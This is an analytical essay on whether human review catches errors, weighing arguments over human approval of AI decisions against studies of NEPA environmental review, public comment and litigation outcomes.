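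Amazon, by contrast, recently added reviews by senior engineers for software changes made with AI help. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Even so, a company with strong reasons to move fast judged the reviews worth the extra work, though this does not prove that they catch mistakes.

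### Rivals and attackers will not wait

The most forceful official statement of the competitive argument comes from the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). In a January 9 strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how reliably an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

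The memo turns this judgment into procedure. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers," and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A later strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

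Hegseth's argument holds only if the advantage a rival gains during a delay outweighs the failures that testing would have prevented. He estimates neither in the memo. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* supports part of the argument. He says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the military that builds them into its operations fastest, and that a three-month lead in model quality can quickly disappear. But if a three-month lead matters so little, the military could spend some of that time testing a new model while still using the old one. CNAS (2026), a defense think tank, calls the strategy's urgency appropriate and adds that alignment will become more important.

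Most of the memo is about how fast the military adopts AI, not whether a person approves each action. A force could test a system for six months and then let it act in seconds, or adopt it tomorrow and require approval for every use. The case against individual approval is strongest when nobody can reach a reviewer in time. For example, the strategy for warships requires AI systems to keep working when an enemy jams communications, which could cut off a reviewer on shore.

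Computer security has a similar problem. If an intruder can copy a company's files in ten minutes, a defense that waits half an hour for approval will act too late. This argument holds only if the attack is faster than the review and a false alarm does less harm than the delay. If one employee's laptop is disconnected by mistake, a technician can quickly reconnect it, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records could endanger lives.

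### A person may add little to a more accurate system

Cheek would remove people from decisions that machines make both better and faster. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine could still improve its decisions, because the reviewer may notice different mistakes. Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer's changes are right.

Suppose the benefits system gets 100 of its 10,000 daily claims wrong. Caseworkers review all the claims and fix 60 of the errors, but they reverse 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which creates 99 new errors. The office now has 139 wrong decisions instead of 100. If the caseworkers reverse only 0.2% of the correct decisions, they create about 20 new errors, and the total falls to about 60.

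In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. In the example, review helps as long as f stays below about 0.6%. If the system improves until it gets only 10 claims a day wrong, f must stay below about 0.06%, or six claims in 10,000. So the argument against review gets stronger as AI systems improve, unless reviewers also become more careful about when they intervene. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and an office might reasonably accept several small new mistakes to prevent one family from losing its home.

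### Waiting has victims

Cheek's best example of harmful human delay is automatic emergency braking. The car can begin to stop before the driver has noticed the danger, and if it had to wait for the driver's permission, people would die. This argument is the AI counterpart of the complaint about slow permits, and it holds only if waiting does harm and the check causes the wait.

Whether a benefits office should remove a check depends on the decision being reviewed. A family that has applied for help goes without money while a caseworker reviews an approval, so the delay harms them even when the review finds nothing wrong. But a review before the office stops a family's payments protects that family, so the two decisions need different rules.

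Some people in the industry would match human oversight to the damage an error could do. At an Amazon Web Services conference, a speaker named Schmidt said that an AI agent protecting a company's live website needs more human oversight than one protecting a "toy box" for experiments, because errors in the toy box do much less damage (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Cheek, too, would save people's attention for cases where delegating to AI could do serious damage. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, puts more weight on what happens before a system is in use. Moore (2026) reported in November, in *'Get the foundation right'*, that Garman said AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying the technology.

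NEPA's categorical exclusions already sort projects by risk. Any such system depends on someone recognizing the dangerous cases in advance. Amazon would probably have considered an outdated internal wiki a low risk until an engineer acted on advice that an AI agent drew from it.

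## Whether environmental review and public comment change projects

If gas fields and power lines came out of environmental review exactly as proposed, the review would have corrected no errors, though NEPA might still discourage bad proposals in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much projects change during review, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

Research on NEPA is thin for a law more than fifty years old. Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier work in *Toward NEPA performance* and found that most researchers had either relied on experts' opinions of the process or examined at most about two dozen impact statements. The American studies below cover project reviews that took place before the cutbacks of 2025.

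### How often agencies credit comments

One of the larger recent counts is *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025), by Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues. They examined 108 environmental impact statements (EISs) from a 22-year period and report that public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of them.

An agency can change its plans in several ways. In the power line example, BLM might add an alternative route to its study or redraw an existing one. It might change the mitigation plan, the measures that reduce a project's harm, such as stopping work while birds are nesting. Or it might switch its preferred alternative from a northern route to a southern one. Stava and colleagues counted these changes separately and noted how often the agency cited public comments as the reason.

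| What the agency changed | Reviews with such a change | Reviews in which it credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| The alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| The mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| The preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Some of the published percentages do not match these counts. Stava and colleagues write that 11% of the reviews led to an entirely new preferred alternative, but 21 of 104 is 20%. The 11% may cover only plans that did not appear in the draft, while the 20% may cover any switch from one plan to another. The overall rate of 62% is slightly lower than the 64% they give for changed alternatives alone (69 of 108), so they presumably used a stricter definition or a different set of cases for it.

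The most common change, improving an alternative, may also be the least important, because an agency can improve one alternative in response to a comment and then choose a different one, leaving the project unchanged. Switching the preferred alternative affects what gets built much more directly, but agencies did that in only a fifth of the reviews.

All of these figures rest on the agencies' own explanations, and agencies have reasons to credit commenters generously. Giving credit is easy, and it helps show a judge that the agency considered the issues commenters raised. The final EIS must also include replies to the comments, so a change that somebody requested has an obvious place in the document. If a company moves a road because steel has become expensive, there may be no record of the reason.

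The perfect scores in the last two rows are a little suspicious for this reason. Budgets, new surveys and other permits also change plans during a review, and it would be odd if none of them had prompted a new mitigation measure in any of the 45 reviews. When an agency credits a public comment for a change, that is still some evidence of the comment's influence, because the agency cannot easily credit a suggestion that nobody made. But it does not show that the agency would have kept its plan unchanged without the comment.

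Four of the paper's authors, including Stava and Emerson, state the result more strongly in an opinion article for the *Arizona Daily Star*, writing that ideas from the public led agencies to make substantive changes to nearly two-thirds of the projects. They also urge readers to organize early because agencies are shortening their comment periods, so they are advocates of public comment as well as researchers on it. Their advocacy is no reason to dismiss their counts, but an agency's own account of its reasons can't establish that public ideas "led" to the changes.

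Agencies can also change a high share of projects while ignoring most of what people send them. Suppose the public makes 20 suggestions about each project, and each suggestion has an independent 5% chance of changing something. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. About 64% of projects would therefore change, even though agencies turned down 19 of every 20 suggestions.

Some evidence suggests that agencies pass over most comments. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) cites a study by Eckerd, which found that agencies gave over half of comments only minimal acknowledgment in the final environmental impact statement, with the share as high as 80% at some agencies.

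### Why the text of a review can stay the same

Ulibarri and colleagues' own study seems to contradict the count of 108 reviews. They collected impact statements that agencies completed between 2012 and 2017 for water and energy projects in California. Of the 47 projects they identified, 27 had all the documents the researchers needed: a draft, the public comments on it and a final version. They wanted to know whether agencies paid more attention in the final version to the topics the public had raised.

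The researchers divided the possible effects of a project into seven topics: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, appearance and noise, social and cultural effects, and climate change. They listed phrases that suggest each topic, such as "stormwater" for water, and used the lists to label sentences from thousands of environmental documents. They then trained a small neural network on these sentences so that it could recognize the topics even where none of the listed phrases appeared. As examples of irrelevant text, they included sentences from Wikipedia's articles on beer, Star Trek and LeBron James.

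The network then sorted every sentence in the 27 drafts, sets of comments and final statements by topic. The comments often emphasized different topics from the drafts. But the final statements closely matched the drafts, with no statistically detectable change in any topic's share of the text. The typical statement grew by 23 pages, but agencies spread the added material over the topics in much the same proportions. Ulibarri and colleagues conclude that the result calls NEPA's basic logic into question.

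They also offer less damaging explanations. The public can raise concerns during scoping, before the agency writes a draft, so the draft may already reflect them. After almost fifty years of NEPA, officials and their consultants can also guess what people will object to. In both cases, public participation would have influenced the project without causing changes between the draft and the final version. The researchers also noticed that agencies were usually considering only one or two options by the time of the draft. This fits the complaint, described earlier, that agencies settle on a design too soon for comments to improve it.

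The authors acknowledge that the method can miss even a complete reversal of an agency's conclusion. If an agency first wrote that a dam would not harm an endangered fish and then said the opposite in the same number of words, the network would show no change. The authors read some of the statements themselves, found no substantial reversals, and doubted that such reversals were widespread. They also removed the appendices before the comparison, so the final text they compared does not include the agencies' replies to comments.

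An important change can be far too small for this method to detect. Suppose BLM's draft for the power line contains 2,000 sentences on the seven topics, about as many as a typical statement in the study, and 400 of them, or 20%, are about water. A commenter shows that the floodplain map is wrong. BLM corrects the map, moves two towers and adds ten sentences about flooding. Water now takes up 410 of 2,010 sentences, or 20.4%. Stava and colleagues would count this as a change the agency credited to a comment, but Ulibarri and colleagues would see almost no difference.

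An agency can also change the text but leave the project as it is. If BLM feared a lawsuit over flooding, it could add 100 sentences about water without moving any towers, which would raise water's share of the text to almost 24%. The two studies are therefore compatible, because one counts changes that agencies attribute to comments and the other measures how much of the text is about each topic. Neither shows how much the comments improved the projects.

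Wording matters more when an agency writes a federal rule, because the text is the decision. *DOCKET* (2026) tests how often commenters' words end up in rules, using a small OpenAI language model to sort 1,000 comments, each paired with the proposed and final versions of the relevant provision. The model classified 13.8% as cases where the final rule adopted a specific phrase from the comment, 15.8% as cases where the agency addressed the concern in its own words, 35.4% as cases where the agency rejected the suggestion, and 35.0% as cases where the comment and the provision shared only a topic. A human annotator who checked the adopted phrases agreed with the model's classification in 80% of cases.

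These rates cannot be applied directly to construction projects, but they suggest that when researchers count by comment, a substantial minority of comments, though not most, have influence. Agencies were also much more likely to borrow commenters' wording when adding a provision (26.0%) than when revising one (10.8%), which suggests that commenters have more influence over text that an agency has not yet proposed.

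### Smaller impacts in oil and gas projects

A more direct approach is to compare the harm expected from a project at the start of its review with the harm expected at the end. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, did this using 13 impact statements that federal agencies completed between 2004 and 2014 for large oil and gas developments in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming.

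They found that the final decisions would do substantially less damage than the projects companies had first proposed. Forecast emissions of nitrogen oxides, fine dust and coarse dust each fell by at least 23%. Most of the improvement came between the draft and final environmental impact statements, and little came after that. Agencies receive and answer comments between those two versions, so the timing is consistent with comments making a difference.

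However, the stage lasted about a year and a half on average, and during that time companies also had to satisfy the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. The industry was also getting better at directional drilling, which lets a company drill sideways and reach several underground targets from one cleared site, or well pad. With fewer pads, a gas field needs fewer roads and creates less dust. As the technology improved, some companies would probably have adopted it without any review.

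Ruple and Capone accept that such factors explain some of the reductions but argue that they cannot explain all of them. In several of the statements, agencies included alternatives with directional drilling and shared pads that they had developed in response to public comments. Review could therefore plausibly have led companies to use directional drilling earlier than they otherwise would have.

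They also found that impacts fell more when the agency had studied more alternatives, perhaps because a wider search is more likely to turn up a cleaner design that the company can accept. But agencies may also study more alternatives when a project is contentious or its first design leaves a lot of room for improvement. These explanations are hard to separate with only 13 statements.

The study has no control group of similar projects that went through no review. Its baseline is the company's first proposal, which the company chose knowing that a review would follow. A company that expects to lose some wells in review might ask for more than it needs, so part of the measured reduction would not be a real benefit of NEPA. Another company might leave a sensitive valley out of its plans to avoid trouble, a benefit the study would miss.

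The figures are also forecasts. A 23% lower dust forecast in a final EIS means the plan improved, but someone would have to measure the air at the finished gas field to learn whether the forecast was right.

### What changed in 16 land-use plans

Before a company can propose a gas field on federal land, BLM must decide in a land-use plan whether to allow drilling there. These plans work like zoning maps and may cover several million acres. Ruple and Capone, in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, studied 16 revisions of such plans in the same four states over the same period. For each revision, they compared the rules already in force with those in the approved plan.

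The table gives averages per plan. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the revisions did not tend to change the measure. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how much of the change was already in the draft.

| Measure | Old plan | New plan | Change | p-value | Already in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acres open to off-road driving | 616,202 | 205,709 | −67% | 0.0026 | over 99% |
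| Acres open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | 421,125 | −26% | 0.021 | 64% |
| Acres where drillers must stay off the surface | 209,533 | 359,017 | +71% | 0.019 | 68% |
| Acres closed to drilling leases | 171,845 | 245,063 | +43% | 0.0044 | 63% |
| Acres of "critical environmental concern" | 73,292 | 60,269 | −18% | 0.33 | none |
| Expected number of wells | 2,230 | 2,285 | +2% | 0.85 | 27% |

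The new plans restrict more activities than the old ones. But the largest change, the cut in off-road driving, was almost complete by the time the public saw a draft, so comments on the draft cannot have caused it. Comments during scoping might have. BLM also had another reason to act, since two presidential orders required it to decide which areas to open to off-road vehicles and which to close.

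Comments on the drafts may have had more influence on the drilling rules. For example, about a third of the increase in land closed to leasing came after the draft. The acreage figures cannot show whether agencies made these changes because of comments or for other reasons.

The row on areas of critical environmental concern shows that participation can also reduce protection. BLM gives this label to places that need special management, such as for their wildlife or archaeological remains. On average, the drafts slightly increased the labeled area, and the final statements then cut it by about 14,000 acres. Six of the 16 plans were in Utah, where the state government opposes most such labels and said so in its comments. Ruple and Capone think BLM may have reduced the area in response.

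They add that a smaller labeled area did not necessarily mean weaker protection. One Utah plan, for the land around Monticello, cut the labeled area from about 492,000 acres to 73,000. But it also closed more than 600,000 acres to unrestricted off-road driving, and some of the places that lost the label already had stricter protection as possible wilderness. BLM may have given the state the label changes it wanted while protecting much of the land in other ways.

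Ruple and Capone conclude that the tighter rules had little economic cost, because the expected numbers of wells and jobs did not fall. But those numbers are also forecasts, and a company that has to drill sideways from a distant pad may pay more for the same number of wells.

The statistics are weaker than they first appear. The researchers tested 14 measures, which raises the likelihood that at least one would look significant by chance. A common but strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036 here. Only the result on off-road driving would pass. The tests also looked for change in one direction only, because the researchers expected NEPA to reduce harm. Testing for change in either direction would double the p-value for off-road driving to 0.0052, and none of the results would pass. Ruple and Capone chose not to correct for the number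 of tests because doing so raises the risk of missing real effects, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

The more serious problem is that the study cannot separate the effect of the EIS from the effect of writing a new plan. BLM was revising these plans under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, which has its own requirements for public involvement. The old plans could be more than a decade old, and new ones would have differed from them even without NEPA because land uses, scientific knowledge and political priorities had changed. All 16 statements also cited sensitive or endangered species as a reason for some of their restrictions, and the Endangered Species Act protects many of those species independently of NEPA.

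The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped pay for the study, along with the 444S Foundation and the Partnership Project. Ruple and Capone state that the funders had no part in its design, analysis or writing.

### Projects with lighter reviews

The nearest thing to a comparison group comes from a 2005 law that let some oil and gas wells skip most of the process. It created special categorical exclusions for wells, including one for new wells in fields that companies had already begun to develop. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, compared wells that BLM approved under these exclusions with wells that went through an environmental assessment or a full EIS.

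Wells approved under the exclusion for developed fields would disturb an average of 8.31 acres each, counting pads, roads and other facilities, compared with 4.45 acres after an assessment and 2.70 acres after an EIS. The figure for exclusions may be too low, because 43% of those approvals left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities that the wells might later need.

More review did not necessarily cause the greater protection, because the projects also differed in size. An average exclusion covered about four wells, an average assessment 12 and an average EIS more than 3,600. A company that plans thousands of wells at once can have them share roads and storage tanks, and it has a financial reason to do so. Capone and Ruple themselves think piecemeal planning explains much of the difference in protection. A long review may encourage companies to plan on a larger scale, but a company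 could also plan a whole field in advance without any review.

The figure of 2.70 acres per well for impact statements also conflicts with the study's summary table, which gives a total of about 23,400 acres for 47,045 wells, or half an acre per well. The table's total is probably wrong, because the text reports that a single project in the group would have disturbed 55,150 acres. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2.70 figure.

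The comparison between exclusions and assessments is more convincing. One BLM office, in Buffalo, Wyoming, approved all of those wells between 2011 and 2014. The difference of almost four acres per well is large, though its p-value of 0.055 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. BLM still chose which kind of review each project got. According to a government audit that Capone and Ruple cite, BLM offices often chose an assessment when a project looked controversial or might harm wildlife. BLM may have insisted on a smaller footprint for those projects anyway.

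### When somebody else decides, and evidence from abroad

By contrast, Emerson and colleagues report that an older and much larger study, Ginger and Mohai (1993), analyzed several hundred impact statements about proposals to protect land as wilderness and found that the NEPA process had little effect on the decisions. They point out that Congress decides what becomes wilderness, so the agency that wrote each statement did not have the final say. In the oil and gas cases, the same agency studied the project and decided on it. Review may therefore have more effect when the people who learn from it also make the decision.

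By 2012, 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations either had a law on environmental impact assessment or had signed an international agreement on it, so there should be plenty of evidence from other countries. Emerson and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Loomis and Dziedzic of 64 studies worldwide on how well these assessments work. But much research of this kind relies on practitioners' views or on grading the assessment documents. Practitioners, whose work depends on the process, consistently say it is valuable.

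Ratings of environmental impact statements vary widely. Ulibarri and colleagues report that, in Bangladesh, Kabir and Momtaz found that almost all statements for infrastructure and water projects met their criteria for discussing impacts and alternatives, compared with 20% of those for industrial projects. A legal requirement therefore does not guarantee a competent study. These ratings also do not show whether the quality of a study affected the project that was built.

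Hansen and colleagues (2013) studied decisions as well as documents. According to Ulibarri and colleagues' summary, the document had little influence on the final decision, but the working group formed to prepare it influenced the outcome. If this is common, comparing a draft with a final version would miss much of review's effect, because specialists and officials would already have changed the plan in meetings. It would also support Biber's argument that review works partly by bringing new kinds of experts into an agency.

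### How many of the changes corrected a mistake

A change to a project counts as catching an error only if it meets the four conditions set out earlier. One of the 16 land-use plans contains a documented mistake, and that case shows how hard it is to establish that the conditions are met.

In July 2004, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) office in Price, Utah, published a draft plan that left out four places it should have considered as possible areas of critical environmental concern. BLM later called the omission inadvertent and acknowledged that members of the public had sent in information that supported considering them. It published a supplement describing the four places in 2006 and approved the plan in 2008.

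BLM admitted the mistake, but the comment period may not have uncovered it. BLM wrote that the comments "further" supported the need to look at the four places, so someone at BLM may already have noticed the omission. Even without a comment period on the draft, the omission could have come to light through an official, a state agency or a later lawsuit, because the law on federal land planning requires BLM to give priority to such areas.

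It is also unclear whether the supplement, which corrected the mistake, changed what anyone can do on the land. Ruple and Capone do not trace what happened to the four places. They report that over the whole revision, the total area with the label shrank by about 52,000 acres, while the area with strict limits on drilling grew by 217,000 acres. The four places may have received the label or the drilling limits, or BLM may have studied them and decided against protecting them.

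The Los Alamos wildfire warning described earlier is a stronger case because it led to physical changes at the site, although that danger might also have been discovered anyway.

The larger studies do not show that any of the changes they found were caught errors. Stava and colleagues count a change prompted by a resident who dislikes the view the same as one prompted by a hydrologist who finds a wrong map, as long as the agency credits the comment with the change. The acreage that BLM closed to drilling is evidence of a caught error only if opening it would have been a mistake, and a driller might call the same closure a false stop. Ulibarri and colleagues' method could not detect a corrected fact if the correction took up the same amount of text as the mistake.

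None of these researchers set out to count errors, so a count of zero does not mean that review catches none. To count them, a researcher could sample comments that allege a factual mistake and ask independent specialists which allegations were right. The researcher would then check whether the agency corrected the mistake, whether the decision changed, and whether another permit would have exposed the problem anyway. The last step would require the most judgment, but even the first would show how many of the changes in those 108 reviews began with a factual mistake.

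## What lawsuits correct, delay and deter

Comparing a draft with a final decision can show that a project changed, but it rarely shows that the change fixed a mistake. Lawsuits should make mistakes easier to count, because a judge has to decide whether the agency's review was good enough. Critics also blame lawsuits for much of the delay in construction. Almost all the evidence on mistakes and delay predates the *Seven County* ruling, and all of it predates BAAJA, which ended the courts' power to stop a project over a flawed NEPA review.

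### How often opponents sue

People can cite serious research to argue either that NEPA lawsuits are rare or that they are common, mainly because the figures cover different sets of decisions. Opponents challenge about one in 450 of all NEPA decisions, including the smallest. In a sample of 22 large solar projects, they sued over nearly two-thirds.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) gives the lower figure, estimating that opponents challenged 0.22% of NEPA decisions in court. Federal agencies reported 1,499 lawsuits to the White House from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year. Nobody had counted the decisions that opponents could have challenged, so Ruple and Race estimated the number from the impact statements. Agencies published about 513 draft and final statements a year, and Congress's auditors had estimated that these made up about 1% of all NEPA documents, which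 implies about 51,000 decisions a year.

The estimate is rough. Ruple and Race cite figures from Adelman and Glicksman that add up to about 145,000 NEPA documents a year, which would lower the rate to about one in 1,260. The bigger problem is that about 95% of the decisions are categorical exclusions, many of them for minor matters that nobody would take to court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (2025) calls the data "perfectly fine" but rejects the conclusion people often draw from it, that NEPA was never a barrier to energy projects.

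Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, looked only at large projects. They searched legal databases for lawsuits over 355 energy and transport projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement (EIS) between 2010 and 2018, and found suits over 100 of them (28%). Opponents claimed a NEPA violation for 89 of those projects and relied only on other laws for the rest.

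The first two rows of this table come from Ruple and Race, and the others from Bennon and Wilson.

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA lawsuits, 2001–2013 | All NEPA decisions, about 51,000 a year | 0.22% |
| Rulings on whether a final EIS was adequate, 2001–2013 | 2,803 final EISs of every kind | 16% |
| Projects that opponents sued over | 355 energy and transport projects with an EIS | 28% |
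| Transmission lines that opponents sued over | 42 of those projects | 31% |
| Solar projects that opponents sued over | 22 of those projects | 64% |

Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears if we count only impact statements. Ruple and Race's 16% probably also understates how often opponents sued, because it leaves out suits that ended before a ruling. The 31% for transmission lines is the most useful figure for the company planning the imagined power line.

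The solar figure needs more caution. It represents 14 litigated projects, so one lawsuit more or fewer would change it by almost five percentage points. It also leaves out solar farms that NEPA does not cover and those that get a lighter review, so it does not mean that opponents sue over two-thirds of all American solar farms.

Comparisons with fossil fuels are shakier still. The economist Liu (2025), in *Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment*, contrasts the solar rate with a rate of zero for gas and coal plants. But Bennon and Wilson's list included only two gas plants and two coal plants. It also included 18 pipelines, and opponents sued over at least half of them. (Bennon and Wilson give 50% in their text and 56% in their table.)

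Bennon and Wilson also noticed that project types with slower reviews tended to attract fewer lawsuits. Solar projects took an average of 2.4 years to complete the NEPA process, while new highways took 9.6 years and had a litigation rate of only 26%. Bennon and Wilson suggest that a private developer loses money while it waits, so it accepts the risk of a lawsuit to finish the review sooner, whereas a public highway agency can keep revising its documents until they are harder to attack.

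Ruple and Race found a similar pattern among federal agencies and warned that faster reviews might lead to more lawsuits, but they compared only eight agencies and the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). One exception was the Fish and Wildlife Service, which took longer than the typical agency to complete its impact statements but faced the most suits per statement. Highways also differ from solar farms in many other ways, so the extra years of review may not be what prevents the suits.

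### Rulings and time in court

The largest recent collection of cases is *The Procedural Hangover* (2025) by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors permitting reform. It covers more than 1,400 cases in federal district and appeals courts. The institute found that in 26% of rulings, the court identified a legal flaw in the agency's review and ordered the agency to revise or redo its analysis. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years.

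Opponents typically filed their first suit less than six months after the final approval. Shortening the time limit for suing from six years to 150 days, as BAAJA does, may therefore prevent fewer suits than it seems to.

Nineteen months in court could delay a project by more or less than 19 months. Under the old rules, a company could often keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge ordered it to stop. Some companies presumably waited anyway, because they or their lenders did not want to spend money on a project that a court might cancel. Delay could also start long before a suit if an agency spent extra months preparing for one.

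The Breakthrough Institute's earlier study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, gives a longer time because it includes any months between the publication of a review and the lawsuit. It covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, which ended an average of 4.2 years after the review was published. Agencies won about 80% of these appeals.

Biber, the law professor who doubts several of NEPA's supposed benefits, also criticized both of these studies. In Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, he pointed out that the earlier study covered only appeals, so it missed every case that ended in district court. The newer one includes district courts, which he welcomed in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact*. But it relies on decisions that appear in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and many lawsuits end without a decision there. If settled cases and others without a published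 decision usually finish sooner, the typical lawsuit takes less than 19 months.

He also objected that the study covers only projects that drew lawsuits. It therefore cannot show how often projects face lawsuits, or whether the threat of one made other projects better or worse. He suggested listing every proposed project in an important category, such as transmission lines, and following each one through approval and any lawsuit.

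Bennon and Wilson's study comes close to this, although it covers only projects that had completed an EIS, so it misses any that companies abandoned earlier. By the fall of 2022, about 47% of these projects were operating and 14% had failed. Projects that faced a lawsuit were more likely to be cancelled, even after Bennon and Wilson controlled for project type. The lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations, because unpopular or poorly planned projects are more likely both to attract lawsuits and to fail for other reasons.

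*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research group Resources for the Future, looked more directly at the effect of lawsuits and found fewer failures. It examined suits over large renewable projects that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and significantly delayed six others. The agencies and developers usually won.

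### Why a win rate says little about merit

Courts find a flaw in only 26% of rulings, but Biber argues that a low success rate is very weak evidence about the merit of NEPA lawsuits, because it also depends on things like how much it costs to fight a case. Agencies can settle the cases they expect to lose, and opponents can decide not to bring weak ones. Breakthrough's report recommends discouraging "frivolous suits," and Biber thinks it relies on the low success rate to conclude that most suits are baseless.

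Suppose opponents file 40 suits against a highway agency and 40 against a dam agency, and judges always decide correctly. The highway agency fights every case. The dam agency's lawyers recognize most of the seriously flawed reviews and settle those cases.

| | Highway agency | Dam agency |
|---|---|---|
| Suits that opponents file | 40 | 40 |
| Suits over a seriously flawed review | 10 | 28 |
| Suits over a flawed review that the agency settles | 0 | 24 |
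| Suits that reach a ruling | 40 | 16 |
| Rulings for the opponents | 10 | 4 |
| Opponents' win rate | 25% | 25% |

The opponents win a quarter of the rulings in their suits against each agency, but only 25% of the suits against the highway agency had merit, compared with 70% of those against the dam agency. The win rate also depends on which suits the opponents pursue. If they had dropped 20 of their 30 weak suits against the highway agency, they would have won 10 of 20 rulings, doubling their win rate with no change in the agency's reviews.

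Settlements are common enough to affect estimates of how often the government loses. Ruple and Race tallied 1,850 outcomes from 2001 to 2013, of which the government lost 344, or 19%. Excluding settlements and other neutral outcomes raises the government's loss rate to 23%. If every settlement counts as a success for the opponents, they succeeded in 31% of all outcomes. None of these figures is clearly the right one, because an agency may settle either to fix a real mistake or just to end the delay.

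The government's wins also need careful interpretation, because Ruple and Race count as wins cases that opponents withdrew and cases that courts dismissed for reasons unrelated to the review, such as a plaintiff's lack of standing to sue.

Defenders of NEPA lawsuits also infer too much from win rates. Adelman and Glicksman found that environmental plaintiffs won 35% of their cases in district courts, compared with 16% for other plaintiffs. Ruple and Race take this as a sign that environmental groups avoid weak cases. That may be true, but the gap could also arise if agencies more readily settled strong cases brought by companies.

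A settlement can change a project more than most rulings do, and a study that counts only final rulings could miss it. Bennon and Wilson describe the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, which a court halted in 1972 after environmental and community groups sued. The state settled in 1979, agreeing among other things to build housing that it expected to cost $300 million. The freeway's original budget was $500 million. It opened in 1993.

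Even when opponents win, the court may not have caught an error in the strict sense. Ruple and Race report 130 rulings from 2005 to 2013 that a final EIS was inadequate, equal to about 7% of the final statements published in those years. Each ruling identified a breach of the law. To learn how many also caught an error, a researcher would have to check whether the agency then changed its decision.

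### A forest project that later burned

Breakthrough's main example is a forest project in northern California. It illustrates how a lawsuit could raise a valid objection to a review and still make the outcome worse, although the evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

In 2012, the Forest Service completed its review of the Smokey Project, which covered about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest. The plan was to thin trees, do controlled burns and improve wildlife habitat, mainly to reduce the risk of severe wildfire. The agency wrote an environmental assessment and found no significant impact.

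Conservation Congress, an environmental group, sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had not done enough to protect the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017, a federal district court ruled that the agency had not looked hard enough at the effects on the owl's habitat or developed a reasonable range of alternatives. The court halted the project until the agency provided more information.

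The Forest Service provided it, and the court lifted the order in March 2018. Conservation Congress appealed and lost in June 2019. In late summer 2020, the August Complex fire, the largest in California's history, burned more than a million acres, including the entire site.

The court found a real legal flaw, but whether the lawsuit caught an error in the plan depends on what the new information changed. If the Forest Service moved its work away from places where owls nested, the court may have prevented real harm. If the agency kept the same plan and explained it more fully, the lawsuit improved only the document.

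These dates also cannot show whether the lawsuit left the forest more exposed to the fire. The court's order lasted 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire started. The agency may have held back during the appeal, but the appeal ended more than a year before the fire. Other obstacles, such as a shortage of money or staff, could also have delayed the work.

It is also unclear how much the work would have helped. Thinning can make a fire less severe, but the site was less than 1% of the area that burned. Breakthrough accepts that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to the fire, but concludes that the lawsuit probably did more damage to the owl's habitat than the Forest Service could have done. To support that conclusion, a researcher would need to know how badly the site burned and how similar land that crews had already thinned fared.

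If the plan was sound and would have protected the forest, the delay was a false stop, even though the agency's analysis was flawed. If the original plan would have driven out the owls, the lawsuit may have done some good before the fire destroyed the evidence. Breakthrough chose the case to illustrate its argument, so even a clear answer would reveal little about forest lawsuits in general. The institute's broader figures give a better idea of how often courts intervene. Courts halted the work or canceled the approval in nearly a quarter of rulings on projects to remove flammable brush and trees.

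### Losing in court and still stopping a project

Opponents of a project can lose almost every lawsuit and still get what they want. Cape Wind's opponents lost 31 of 32 lawsuits by IFP's count, but the wind farm still failed.

One of those suits ended without a ruling on whether anyone had misjudged the wind farm's effects. Liu describes how ten residents, the town of Barnstable and the Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound sued the developer and a state coastal office, which had agreed that the project's federal permits were consistent with the state's coastal program. The opponents argued that the office should have waited for other state permits and for reviews of historic sites. In 2010, a Massachusetts court dismissed all their claims because the office's agreement was only an advisory step, which a court could not review.

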